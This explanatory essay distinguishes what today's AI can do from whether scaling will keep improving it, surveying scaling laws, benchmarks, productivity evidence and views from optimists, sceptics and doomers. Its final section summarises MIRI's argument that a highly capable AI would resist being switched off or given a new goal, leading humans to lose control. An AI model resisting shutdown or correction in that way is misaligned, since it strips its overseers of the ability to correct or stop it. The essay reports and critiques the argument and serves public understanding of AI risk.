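# Judging What AI Can Do Now Separately From How Far Scaling Will Take It

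## Two separate questions: what AI can do now and whether it will keep improving

Large language models are the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since about 2020, developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means using more computation and data. People who argue about these systems often treat two questions as one. The first is about present capability, which is what existing systems can do with the tools and prompts available today. The second is about trajectory, which is how fast and for how long capability will keep rising. Many people think well of present systems but doubt that making them larger or training them longer will keep bringing comparable gains.

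One in four American adults uses a chatbot every day, according to the Pew figures in El País (Uruguay)'s *A pesar de lo que parece, entre las promesas de la IA*. One of them might be a programmer at a small insurance firm who has a model draft her test code each morning and explain parts of an old program whose makers left years ago. She would complain loudly if her employer cancelled the subscription, yet she expects next year's model to be much like this year's, somewhat cheaper and somewhat less prone to error. These views are compatible, although a colleague tells her that AI must be either a big deal or stalling. She values the model for work it has already helped her finish, while her doubt is a forecast about models that nobody has built.

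Some invented numbers make the difference plain. Suppose her firm keeps a list of 100 routine tasks. A year ago the best model could complete 20 of them, and today it completes 40. Here are three ways the next three years could go:

| | A year ago | Today | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stops | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Each year's gain is half the last | 20 | 40 | 50 | 55 | 57.5 |
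| The gain stays at 20 a year | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |

Every row shows the same level today and the same gain over the past year, so choosing between them requires some other reason to think the gains will hold up or fade. The 40 tasks are worth the same in every row. A firm deciding whether to subscribe this month needs only the "Today" column, while an investor in a data centre that opens in three years is relying on the forecasts at the far right of the table.

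In March 2025, the security researcher Carlini wrote in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that he would not be surprised if models outperformed human experts at most or all economically useful mental work within three to five years. He also would not be surprised if five years brought only "normal" progress, with lower costs and better models but no upheaval. He considered both outcomes possible starting from the same models, and expected something in between.

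### How developers make and scale a language model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, sets those numbers. The training program gives the model a passage with the next word hidden (strictly a token, which may be only part of a word), and the model assigns a probability to every candidate. If the true next word got a low probability, the error is large, and the program adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this over trillions of words.

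Nobody lists the skills a model should learn during training, and some of the skills it learns are surprising. Burry, Clark and colleagues describe one case in *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, a written debate between an investor, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and others. A model could translate a news article into Japanese at roughly a professional's standard, even though its developers had meant to train it only on English text.

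Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts a task, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes the choices behind successful attempts more likely. This works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a machine can check quickly, so it suits code and mathematics better than, say, management. Labs buy many of the practice tasks from outside suppliers. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, calls the average quality of these tasks remarkably low but reports that the leading labs see a clear return on them. Better practice tasks are therefore an obvious source of further gains that does not depend on a larger model.

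In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, the writer Newport compares pretraining to building a car and the later stages of training to souping it up. He says the companies found some time after GPT-4 that bigger pretraining runs were bringing diminishing returns, and that from about autumn 2024 they turned to improving the models they already had.

Developers can also use more computation while the model works on an answer, without changing its weights. This inference-time compute can go into longer reasoning, repeated attempts or many copies working in parallel, and it adds to the cost of every question. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the debate with Burry and colleagues, says that continued gains from this source require exponentially growing running costs. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, finds that many copies get through a large set of problems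 faster, but that their advantage on harder problems often shrinks very quickly. He admits that there are fewer experiments than he would like.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data or training computation. Researchers train a series of smaller models, plot their errors and extend the curve to predict the error of a larger model they have not yet trained. The curve falls smoothly, but a developer must multiply the computation each time to cut the error by the same proportion again.

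A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring, so that anyone can compare one model with another. Some benchmarks use exam questions. Others use jobs, and the evaluation organisation METR sorts its jobs by how long a skilled person needs to do them. Every benchmark has a top score, and its makers tend to choose tasks that a machine can mark.

### Five meanings of "scaling will keep working"

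Someone who says that scaling will keep working may have any of these claims in mind:

- Prediction error will keep falling as developers spend more on training.
- Benchmark scores will keep rising.
- Models will keep getting more useful in real work.
- The gains will stay worth what they cost.
- The same approach will reach AGI, artificial general intelligence, in the sense of AI that matches people across nearly all mental work.

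A scaling law covers only the claim about prediction error. In *Scaling realities*, an Interconnects essay written after OpenAI's o1 model and before GPT-5, Lambert said he had heard nothing inside the labs to suggest that the laws were failing. He wrote that the curves had begun to bend slightly, but more spending was straightening them out. He also held that improvement was slowing for users, especially the average user. His report on the labs is hearsay and about two years old, but the two claims are reasonably consistent, because prediction error is an average over all kinds of text. A model can get better at guessing rare surnames and the wording of legal notices, which lowers the average without helping the programmer at the insurance firm. Newport described diminishing returns in capability, so he and Lambert could both have been right about the same months.

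A benchmark score can rise without a fall in prediction error, or stop rising while prediction error keeps falling. Reinforcement learning or longer reasoning can raise a score without a larger pretraining run. A score can also stop rising because the test is too easy to measure further improvement. According to One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, METR found in 2026 that its existing tasks could no longer measure the strongest models accurately, so a plateau after that point would have reflected the limits of the tasks.

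Much of the current dispute is about how useful AI is in real work. In August 2025 the AI critic Gary Marcus told Newport that he did not hear many companies saying the 2025 models were a lot more useful than those of 2024, despite their better benchmark results. In programming, that remark soon became outdated. Anthropic now says that its model Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code its engineers merge. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, 2026) repeats this figure. The number comes from the company itself, and a share of code does not measure value, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the tool had stopped getting more useful to programmers.

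Naam later makes a stronger case for Marcus's broader point in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares forecasts built on benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. He finds real capabilities impressive but far below the projections, with the gap widening from June to October 2026. But the gap can widen while both are rising, if the projections rise faster. His evidence counts against inferring usefulness from benchmark charts, but it does not show that usefulness has stopped growing.

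The Korea Times suggests why AI might advance faster in some fields than in others. Coding, mathematics and weather forecasting offer plenty of data, quick feedback and clear right answers, while a search for a cancer cure offers much less of these. Some problems are also limited by something other than thinking. In the Manhattan Project, for example, cleverer physicists would not have got the uranium and plutonium plants built much sooner. Those plants took 80 percent of the budget, while Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the atomic bomb, took about 4 percent.

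A fixed level of AI capability has become much cheaper, while improving the best models has become more expensive. By One Useful Thing's figures, a correct answer on a hard graduate-level science test used to cost 30 cents and now costs four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold drop. The Korea Times puts this year's expected capital spending at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at roughly $760 billion. Neither figure shows whether the next improvement will be profitable. Computer chips also became harder to improve: the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that doubling a chip's density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The doublings still continued for decades because the industry kept finding the money for the extra researchers. Whether AI developers can do the same depends on what customers do with the models, which scaling laws don't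 predict.

Critics most firmly reject the claim that scaling will lead to AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks on which these models run, said in May 2025 that scaling up language models simply would not produce human-level AI (transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). In April 2026, Brown University (2026) reported a talk in which he still treated the approach as essentially a dead end. He doesn't doubt that human-level AI is possible, but he wants systems that learn from video, audio and scientific data to predict the results of an action, and then use those predictions to plan. He also has a stake in the answer, since his company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to pursue this alternative.

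Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has a more specific reason for doubt, El País (Uruguay) reports. He says language models generalise much worse than people do, so a model may master a thousand algebra exercises and still lack the principle needed to solve the next one.

*AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* includes an apology for the word "plateau" in its title. The view it describes allows language models to keep improving at some things indefinitely, as long as they stay bad at others that matter a great deal. Similarly, a chess engine would stay at 50 percent on a test that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, however much its chess improved.

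Lambert is now about as optimistic as one can be without predicting general superintelligence. He expects models to become superhuman at engineering large clusters of chips within a few years, and he expects the effective cost of using models to fall near-exponentially. He also thinks it reasonable to expect AI to take over much of pretraining research in two to three years. He does not think these advances will make models dramatically different in nature, and he accepts that economically valuable superhuman ability may never extend beyond mathematics and coding.

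His position is consistent because falling prediction error leads to AGI only if several other claims are also true. Lower error must bring broad skill, that skill must hold up outside tests, someone must keep funding the work, and this kind of training must be able to teach every essential ability. A person can accept that error will keep falling and still reject any one of these claims. AI can also become more useful without a fall in prediction error, as when a company builds a better product around an unchanged model.

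### Three senses of "useful now"

Someone who calls today's AI useful may mean that it can do a task, that people benefit from using it, or that it raises a firm's profit or output.

Whether a model can do a task depends on how much help it gets. El País (Uruguay) describes research by the freelancing platform Upwork in which AI agents failed at many simple jobs when working alone, but had considerably higher success rates when skilled people worked with them. Anyone describing what a model can do should therefore state whether they mean alone or with skilled help.

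An AI tool that can do a task does not necessarily make its users more productive. Willison (2025) quotes the programmer Thomas Ptacek, who complained that very talented people were doing work "that LLMs already do better, out of spite". The AI tools of early 2025 could certainly write code, but in a randomised experiment by METR, experienced programmers who knew their code well took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use them. Programmers' own impressions do not settle whether the tools help. In the debate with Burry and colleagues, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark mentions a company survey in which Anthropic's developers reported a 50 percent boost from Claude. Patel replies that METR had found self-reports to be well above true productivity, and sometimes wrong about whether it had risen or fallen. However, METR's experiment tested tools that programmers have since replaced.

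Profit and output are even less direct evidence of what AI can do. Clark gives the example of a company that produces ten times as much code while its tools for reviewing code have improved only twofold. If every line needs review, its output of finished software can at most double. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites a survey in which 88 percent of organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2025, and an estimate that generative AI accounted for only 5.7 percent of working hours by August of that year. The article concludes that firms are far from exhausting the AI they already have. That seems right, but the article also attributes the slowdown METR found to organisational bottlenecks, even though METR's experiment tested individual programmers working on familiar code.

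Confusing these senses produces bad headlines. An MIT study became famous for finding that 95 percent of companies that had tried AI got no value from it. El País (Uruguay) explains that the figure covered custom-built systems that had not left the pilot stage after six months. Employees at about 90 percent of the surveyed companies were using chatbots through personal accounts, and the study did not measure what they gained.

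A person can judge AI favorably in one respect and unfavorably in another. Complex Machinery's newsletter piece *It's just a tool* (2026) describes generative AI as fine as a technology but increasingly unlikely to bring widespread positive returns.

### How the question arose

Clark told Burry and colleagues that in 2017 most researchers hoped to reach general systems by training agents from scratch on harder and harder tasks, often games. He said the agents became superhuman at those tasks but no more general. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which gave developers a way to predict how much a larger model would reduce prediction error. GPT-3 followed that year and GPT-4 in 2023. While each larger model was plainly better than the one before, few people outside the field had a reason to separate what AI could do from whether it would keep improving,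 though some critics were already predicting a plateau.

In late 2024, The Information and Bloomberg reported that new models at OpenAI and Google were falling short of the companies' hopes. By then OpenAI had released o1, which relied on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so "scaling" no longer meant just one thing. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Two weeks later, Newport asked whether current AI was about as good as it would get for a while. Within months, programmers were telling each other that Claude Opus 4.5 was much better than any earlier model.

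By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in the mathematics of fluids, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei was asking the industry to slow down because capabilities were outrunning the ability to control them. The doubters had mostly narrowed their claims. Naam argued that self-improvement and large numbers of agents would both meet diminishing returns. The economist Noah Smith republished that argument on his blog and wondered how much it mattered while the underlying models were still improving so steadily. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania writes that people who regard AI as a normal technology look to market indicators, while his critic points to capability measures that have been rising exponentially.

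## The case for valuing present AI while doubting further scaling

The position is easiest to defend when its holders concede a lot. They can grant that models write good code and help prove theorems, and that next year's models will be better, and still doubt that more computation and data will supply what is missing. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, came close to this view in a November 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He expected the current approach to bring some further progress and then peter out, but he thought companies stuck at that point could still earn enormous revenue. A few days later he clarified in a post that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing.

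This claim is much narrower than "AI has hit a wall", and one year of strong progress in AI models doesn't refute it. That is also a weakness, because no result could count against the doubters unless they say what is missing and how to tell when AI has it. Some doubters do specify this, and their concerns are quite different from one another.

### A missing idea

Sutskever worries about how models learn. He asked Patel to imagine two students of competitive programming. One practises for ten thousand hours and memorises every known technique, while the other practises for a hundred hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, because whatever let her learn so quickly will help her with other work too. Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, only more so. Training a model on more contest problems will raise its contest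 scores, but the model will still need a huge amount of practice for the next subject.

He says researchers tried out ideas from about 2012 to 2020, then mostly scaled up one recipe from 2020 to 2025, which suited companies because it was a low-risk way to spend money. He thinks the field now has to go back to trying out ideas, this time with very large computers, and he doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. Yet he guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away, so someone can doubt scaling and still expect human-level AI by the early 2030s.

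Yann LeCun has a specific replacement in mind, which he calls a world model. A language model picks its next token from a fixed list, so it can put a probability on every candidate. Video offers no such list. If a camera pans across a room, nobody can predict the exact pattern of the carpet that is about to come into view, and a system that tries to predict every pixel wastes most of its effort on details like that. LeCun's design works in three steps:

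- The system compresses what it sees into a summary that leaves out unpredictable detail.
- It learns to predict the next summary from the current one and a proposed action.
- To plan, it runs many possible actions through this predictor and picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

He supports this with an argument about data. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes through the eyes as a large language model's training text contains, and the child learned how objects fall and break without reading anything. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical and so most of those bytes carry little information. People who are blind from birth also grow up to reason as well as anyone else. The comparison does show that text leaves a lot out, but not that a model needs video to make up for the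 loss. LeCun had not softened his position by his April 2026 talk.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that others have independently verified it. A model that could only repeat techniques from its training would be unlikely to help with such a proof. But proofs can be checked, so a model can practise on them almost without limit, and Sutskever, who compares models to a student with ten thousand hours of practice, never denied that such a student wins contests. The proof is therefore strong evidence that models can contribute something new, but much weaker evidence about how efficiently they learn. An office job would test that better, since a new employee has only a few weeks of experience to learn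 from and nobody scores each attempt.

### Inputs that run short or cost too much

Other doubters focus more on what developers have to buy to improve models than on what the models lack. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who used to run the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that size has become a poor guide to quality because better training methods let small models outperform large ones. She cites Falcon 180B, a leading open model of 2023 with 180 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Within about a year, Llama 3 8B was outperforming it with 8 billion.

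How much this says against scaling depends on what one counts. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama's about 15 trillion, which gives:

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
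| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.7 × 10²⁴ |

The smaller model needed only about a fifth of the computation, so Hooker is right that methods improved a great deal. It was also trained on more than four times as much text, and using more data is scaling too. Both models are long out of date, but the lesson about parameter counts still holds. Developers who get more from each unit of computation can improve their models on a fixed budget. They can also use the better methods in larger models, so better efficiency alone is no reason to expect large models to stop improving.

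Hooker's concerns reappeared in a more official setting in November 2026, in *AI Goes Mainstream*, the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). AI100 is a Stanford project that every five years asks a panel of experts to assess the state of the field. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge chaired this year's panel of twelve, which included Hooker (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*).

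The AI100 panel credits scaling with the chief advances in generative AI over the past five years, but says that the approach is meeting limits of data and computation and that the frontier is moving towards reasoning and inference-time compute. This is the first of the twelve takeaways listed by Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. According to Constantin, the panel thinks better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning will drive the next phase because good new data is getting scarce and the computation for leading models has become too expensive.

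Part of what the panel expects is still scaling, since a model that reasons for longer uses more computation, but who pays and when would change. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and the finished model answers 10 billion questions, so training costs 10 cents an answer. If customers ask twice as many questions, that falls to 5 cents. But if the developer improves each answer by adding 10 cents' worth of reasoning, that cost stays at 10 cents an answer however many questions customers ask. Paying for extra reasoning makes much more sense for hard questions with valuable answers, like an open problem in mathematics, than for a request to tidy up an email.

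Spending on chips and data centres has outgrown earlier investment booms, yet Constantin reports that the panel finds no sign of a payoff in national economic statistics or company earnings. The panel concludes that AI "is not yet paying its way". The same experts think that AI is already transforming software development, mathematics and the creative industries, and shortening the time research takes, so they clearly don't take poor returns as a sign that the tools are poor. Useful tools can bring poor returns partly because users keep much of the benefit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the value of generative AI to American consumers at $172 billion a year by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier, and most of the tools are free or nearly free. A student who would pay $50 a month for a chatbot but gets it free receives $50 of value each month that no company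 can book as revenue.

The last of the panel's takeaways, as Smith lists them, is that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented and that, if it continues, the next five should surprise people just as much. The panel doesn't promise that the pace will continue, but it doesn't predict a plateau either. The takeaways describe a change of method, which is a weaker claim than the headline's "scaling is running out of road."

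The Stanford institute that runs AI100 also publishes the annual AI Index, which sounds quite different. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes capabilities as advancing quickly, and OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) summarises the finding as "accelerating, not plateauing". The two positions are compatible because the Index records what models had achieved by the time of publication, while the AI100 panel is worried about supplies for future training runs. Progress can accelerate until a shortage takes effect, and developers may find a way round the shortage before then.

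### Years of work on reliability

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led the AI team at Tesla, expects AI to keep improving without a sudden leap. In October 2025 he told Patel that agents able to work like an employee were about a decade away. Among other things, he said, existing agents could not keep learning from their own experience or use a computer competently. He thought these problems were difficult but solvable. He described himself as far more pessimistic than the people he met in San Francisco, but far more optimistic than those who dismiss AI.

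His years on self-driving cars had taught him how far a working demonstration is from a dependable product. He talks about "nines" of reliability: 90 percent is one nine, 99 percent is two, and each further nine takes roughly as much work as the one before. The effect is easiest to see on a job with many steps. Suppose an agent must get 20 steps right in a row to process an insurance claim:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole job | Failures per 1,000 jobs |
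|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 878 |
| 99% | 82% | 182 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 20 |

The agent in the top row succeeds in 12 of every hundred attempts, and filming one of those successes could already produce an impressive video. The agent in the middle row would save an employee a lot of time if she checked its work. An insurer might consider letting only the bottom-row agent run alone, and 20 of every thousand customers would still get a wrong result. Real agents can sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes, so their success rates would be higher than this simple multiplication suggests. The arithmetic still explains how Karpathy could admire the models and expect ten more years of work.

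Karpathy had found coding agents of little use on a program he was writing at the time, but the coding models that followed soon made his experience a poor guide to what agents could do for programmers. His forecast for agents in general is harder to judge after only a year. Naam's comparison of forecasts with OpenAI's internal data offers some support, because the length of task that models completed with 80 percent success was far below the forecasts between June and October. Slow growth in task length at a high success rate is what we would expect if Karpathy is right, but also if the forecasts were simply too high. Five months of data from one company can't settle which explanation is correct.

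### Slow diffusion without a plateau

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that inventing new AI methods, building products and getting people to adopt them each happen at their own speed. Even if invention were very fast, product development and adoption would still move at the pace of people and institutions. This argument is different from doubting scaling, though the two often appear in lists of people who do. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which is a high assessment of the technology.

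People who make this case compare AI to electricity. Early factory owners who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, although the motors had been good enough long before then. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic model today is in a similar position, since it must still decide who is responsible for a missed tumour, connect the model to its records and change what its radiologists do all day. A better model would not make these changes much faster.

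Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on AI progress reaching a plateau. In November 2025 they published a list of points on which they agreed with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. One was that models would probably soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks. They would be unlikely to agree to that if they were counting on a plateau.

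The confusion arises because slow diffusion and slow progress can look the same in economic figures. Suppose today's models could do 40 percent of the work in some industry and firms use them for a tenth of that, so that AI does 4 percent of the work. Here are two ways this could rise to 6 percent:

| | Work that models could do | Share of it that firms hand over | Work that AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
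| Today | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Models stall, adoption grows | 40% | 15% | 6% |
| Models improve, adoption stalls | 60% | 10% | 6% |

An economist who sees only the last column cannot tell the two futures apart. Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents are also largely the people who annoy the scaling doubters, and disappointing company returns please both groups. A good way to separate the views is to ask what would embarrass their holders:

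| Who | What they expect to slow things down | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and LeCun | Models learn too inefficiently | A scaled-up language model that masters an unfamiliar job from a few weeks' experience |
| Hooker and the AI100 panel | Data and affordable computation run short | Ever larger training runs that earn back their cost |
| Karpathy | Reliability takes years of work | Agents that do whole jobs unsupervised within a year or two |
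| Narayanan and Kapoor | People and institutions adopt slowly | Whole industries that reorganise around AI within a few years |

If a far more capable model came out next spring, it would count against the views in the top three rows but not against Narayanan and Kapoor's. If progress stopped tomorrow and firms then transformed themselves with existing models, that would count against only Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A person can hold several of these views at once, but someone who holds only Narayanan and Kapoor's is not disputing scaling.

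### Can the two judgments be kept apart?

Defenders of scaling have a good reply to this. They argue that nobody can praise present AI systems while doubting further scaling, because scaling produced those systems, revenue from them pays for more computation, and they help researchers build their successors.

The argument from scaling's past success is the easiest to answer. A method's past success is a reason to expect more of it, and anyone who ignored that reason over the past six years made some poor forecasts. But the reason weakens when conditions change. The AI100 panel gives scaling full credit for the past five years, then points out that data is now scarcer and computation more expensive. Those two positions are consistent. A doubter who can't name any such change, and simply feels that the success must end, has a much weaker case.

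Revenue is a stronger connection. Stanford HAI finds that leading AI companies reached meaningful revenue in a short time, while their spending on computation also rose significantly. If customers pay more for each better model, useful products can finance further scaling for years. Whether they can do so indefinitely depends on two growth rates. Imagine a company for which each clearly better model costs three times as much to train as the last (all figures in billions of dollars):

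| | First model | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | 5 | 15 | 45 | 135 |
| Revenue, if each model doubles it | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Revenue, if each model triples it | 10 | 30 | 90 | 270 |

If training costs start at half of revenue and triple with each model, a company whose revenue also triples can carry on, because training always takes half. If revenue only doubles, the third model costs more to train than the company takes in, even though revenue is still growing and customers like each model better than the last. Investors can cover the gap for a while, and cheaper training methods can narrow it. So useful products do help fund further scaling, but they can be popular and still not bring in enough to pay for it. The panel's remark that AI is not yet paying its way suggests that investors are covering part of the cost now.

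AI's role in research is the hardest point for the doubters to answer. According to Williams, an assessment by METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. If so, what models can do today has already changed how fast they improve. The doubters can reply that faster work does not remove every obstacle, because even if an assistant writes experiments in an hour, researchers still have to wait for chips to run them. They can also say that such help mostly speeds up research along familiar lines, much like getting Sutskever's first student through her ten thousand hours more quickly.

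That last reply is risky for anyone who thinks the field needs a new idea. Finding one is research, so models that help with research should shorten the wait. If LeCun's world models work, language models may well write much of their code.

The two judgments are logically separate, but one can still be evidence for the other, and how strong that evidence is depends on what a person values AI for. The programmer at the insurance firm can learn little about the next model from her satisfaction with the current one. An AI researcher who says that a model now does a quarter of her work has much less room to doubt that progress will continue, because the model is speeding up the development of better models. If she still expects a slowdown, she should be able to say which obstacle her faster work will run into.

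### Williams on direction and speed

Dan Williams, who writes the blog Conspicuous Cognition, broadly sympathizes with the doubters but thinks they often claim too much. He criticizes a set of beliefs he calls the superintelligence perspective. Its adherents expect AI to automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, greatly speeding up progress. They expect this to lead quickly to systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every mental task, and those systems to transform the world very soon after they arrive, perhaps making a century of technological progress in a decade.

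Williams calls his own camp "responsible AI scepticism". Its members must acknowledge that AI capabilities have progressed rapidly. That rules out calling today's systems fancy autocomplete, denying abilities they plainly have, and confidently predicting that deep learning is about to hit a wall. It also rules out assuming that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could reproduce. Williams counts Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the responsible sceptics.

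He then points out that each belief in the superintelligence perspective combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. For example, "AI will automate AI research" is a claim about direction, and "within a few years" is a claim about speed. He argues that the best sceptical reasons apply only to claims about speed and scale. One is a general presumption against extraordinary predictions. People should want very good evidence before they expect the largest and fastest transformation in human history in the next few years. This presumption is a strong reason to doubt a date in the near future, but almost no reason to doubt that AI will gradually take over more research, which is already happening.

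Most of the views above fit his pattern. Karpathy's argument about nines implies slower progress toward the same outcome, and in Narayanan and Kapoor's account, hospitals eventually reach it too. The AI100 panel expects engineers to change their methods and continue making progress.

Williams argues that since none of the sceptical arguments he knows of is decisive, sceptics must allow that the people they disagree with might be right, and governments should give that possibility a lot of weight. Suppose a government needs six years to write and test rules for AI systems that run their own research. It can wait a while if such systems arrive in fifteen years, but it is already late if they arrive in three. An official who puts only a one-in-five chance on the short timetable still has good reason to start now, and since she thinks the systems are coming either way, the work won't be wasted.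 She can conclude that she will need rules from the direction of AI progress alone, but whether she has time to write good ones depends on its speed.

Williams weakens his argument by excluding confident predictions of a wall from responsible scepticism at the outset. It is then partly a matter of definition that the remaining scepticism doesn't dispute the direction. The exclusion seems fair after the past two years, but it doesn't answer someone with a good argument for a lasting halt.

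LeCun agrees that machines will one day match people but denies that language models will lead to that. If he is right, a chart of how quickly language models are improving is little help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive, since it will require a different kind of system. That might take decades, or it might happen sooner than one would predict from the chart if the new system works well and the data centres are already built.

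## How this view differs from hype, from doom and from dismissal

LeCun belongs neither with those who think AI is a fraud nor with the believers, because the camps disagree about several things at once: how useful today's models are, where they are heading and how dangerous they are. People sometimes group him with the first camp because he rejects the big AI companies' forecasts, but he also expects machines to match people one day, as the believers do.

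### The optimists

Hype ordinarily means claiming more than the evidence supports, usually to sell something. Serious optimists have a more substantial case, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out at length in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He says he had mostly avoided the subject until then, partly because AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits.

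He imagines a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It can work alone on a task for weeks, and its owner can run millions of copies, each thinking ten to a hundred times faster than a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how much it would speed up biology.

Amodei estimates that major discoveries such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, made about once a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries also came later than they needed to. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. Amodei concludes that having many more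 talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as frequent. At that pace, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress, which is the essay's central prediction, as quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024).

Amodei does not expect this to happen overnight, because cells take time to grow and trials on patients take years. If researchers need six years to find a drug and six more to test it, finding it ten times faster cuts the total from 12 years to 6.6. Even an instant search would leave the six years of testing. But he argues that AI would gradually find ways around such limits, for example by replacing some animal experiments with quicker laboratory methods.

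Someone who doubts scaling can accept all of this, because the essay assumes that powerful AI will come reasonably soon and argues only about what would follow. Amodei thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Optimists base the forecast itself mainly on the trend. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued similarly in his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* that deep learning had become predictably better with scale, so superintelligence might be only a few thousand days away.

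Extrapolating a trend that has held for years has the great advantage of requiring no theory of intelligence. But without a theory of why the trend has held, nobody can say when it will stop.

### The case for catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked for two decades on how to control very capable AI. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that whoever builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). MIRI's *The Problem* gives the argument in steps.

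The first step is that AI will not stop at human level. Within a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Human brains are also hard to enlarge, partly because a baby's head must fit through the birth canal, while a company can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

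MIRI then argues that an AI able to finish long, difficult jobs must be good at getting past obstacles. The chess program Stockfish never goes easy on an opponent, though it has no feelings about winning. If a much more capable system had a goal in the wider world, a person trying to switch it off would be an obstacle, because it couldn't achieve the goal while switched off. So would a person trying to give it a different goal.

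This would do no harm if the goal were good, but MIRI thinks developers cannot ensure that it is. They "grow" models by training and do not design what goes on inside them, so they can reward good behaviour without knowing what produces it. Evolution, for example, favoured people who ate well and so gave us a taste for sugar and fat, which helped our ancestors but now leads us to eat junk food. Engineers usually fix such problems by trial and error, but a mistake with a superintelligent system might leave nobody alive to try again. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments act early and strongly.

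Critics find the doom view much too confident. Kraus (2025) makes that complaint in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that people worried about AI safety offer no standard argument that others could answer.

The comparison with Stockfish seems to me the weakest link in the chain.

Programmers gave Stockfish a single explicit goal, while a language model learns from text to imitate many different people and may pick up their habits of compromise along with their skills. Training on long tasks could erode those habits. Experiments on models trained this way can help show whether it does, so the argument is more testable than its critics acknowledge.

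### One forecast, opposite conclusions

Optimists and pessimists both expect rapid progress to carry AI past human ability, perhaps within years. As evidence that superhuman AI may be close, MIRI quotes an interview in which Amodei calls himself "a believer in exponentials". The two sides disagree about whether developers can keep such systems under control. A scaling doubter disputes the forecast that both sides share, before the question of control comes up.

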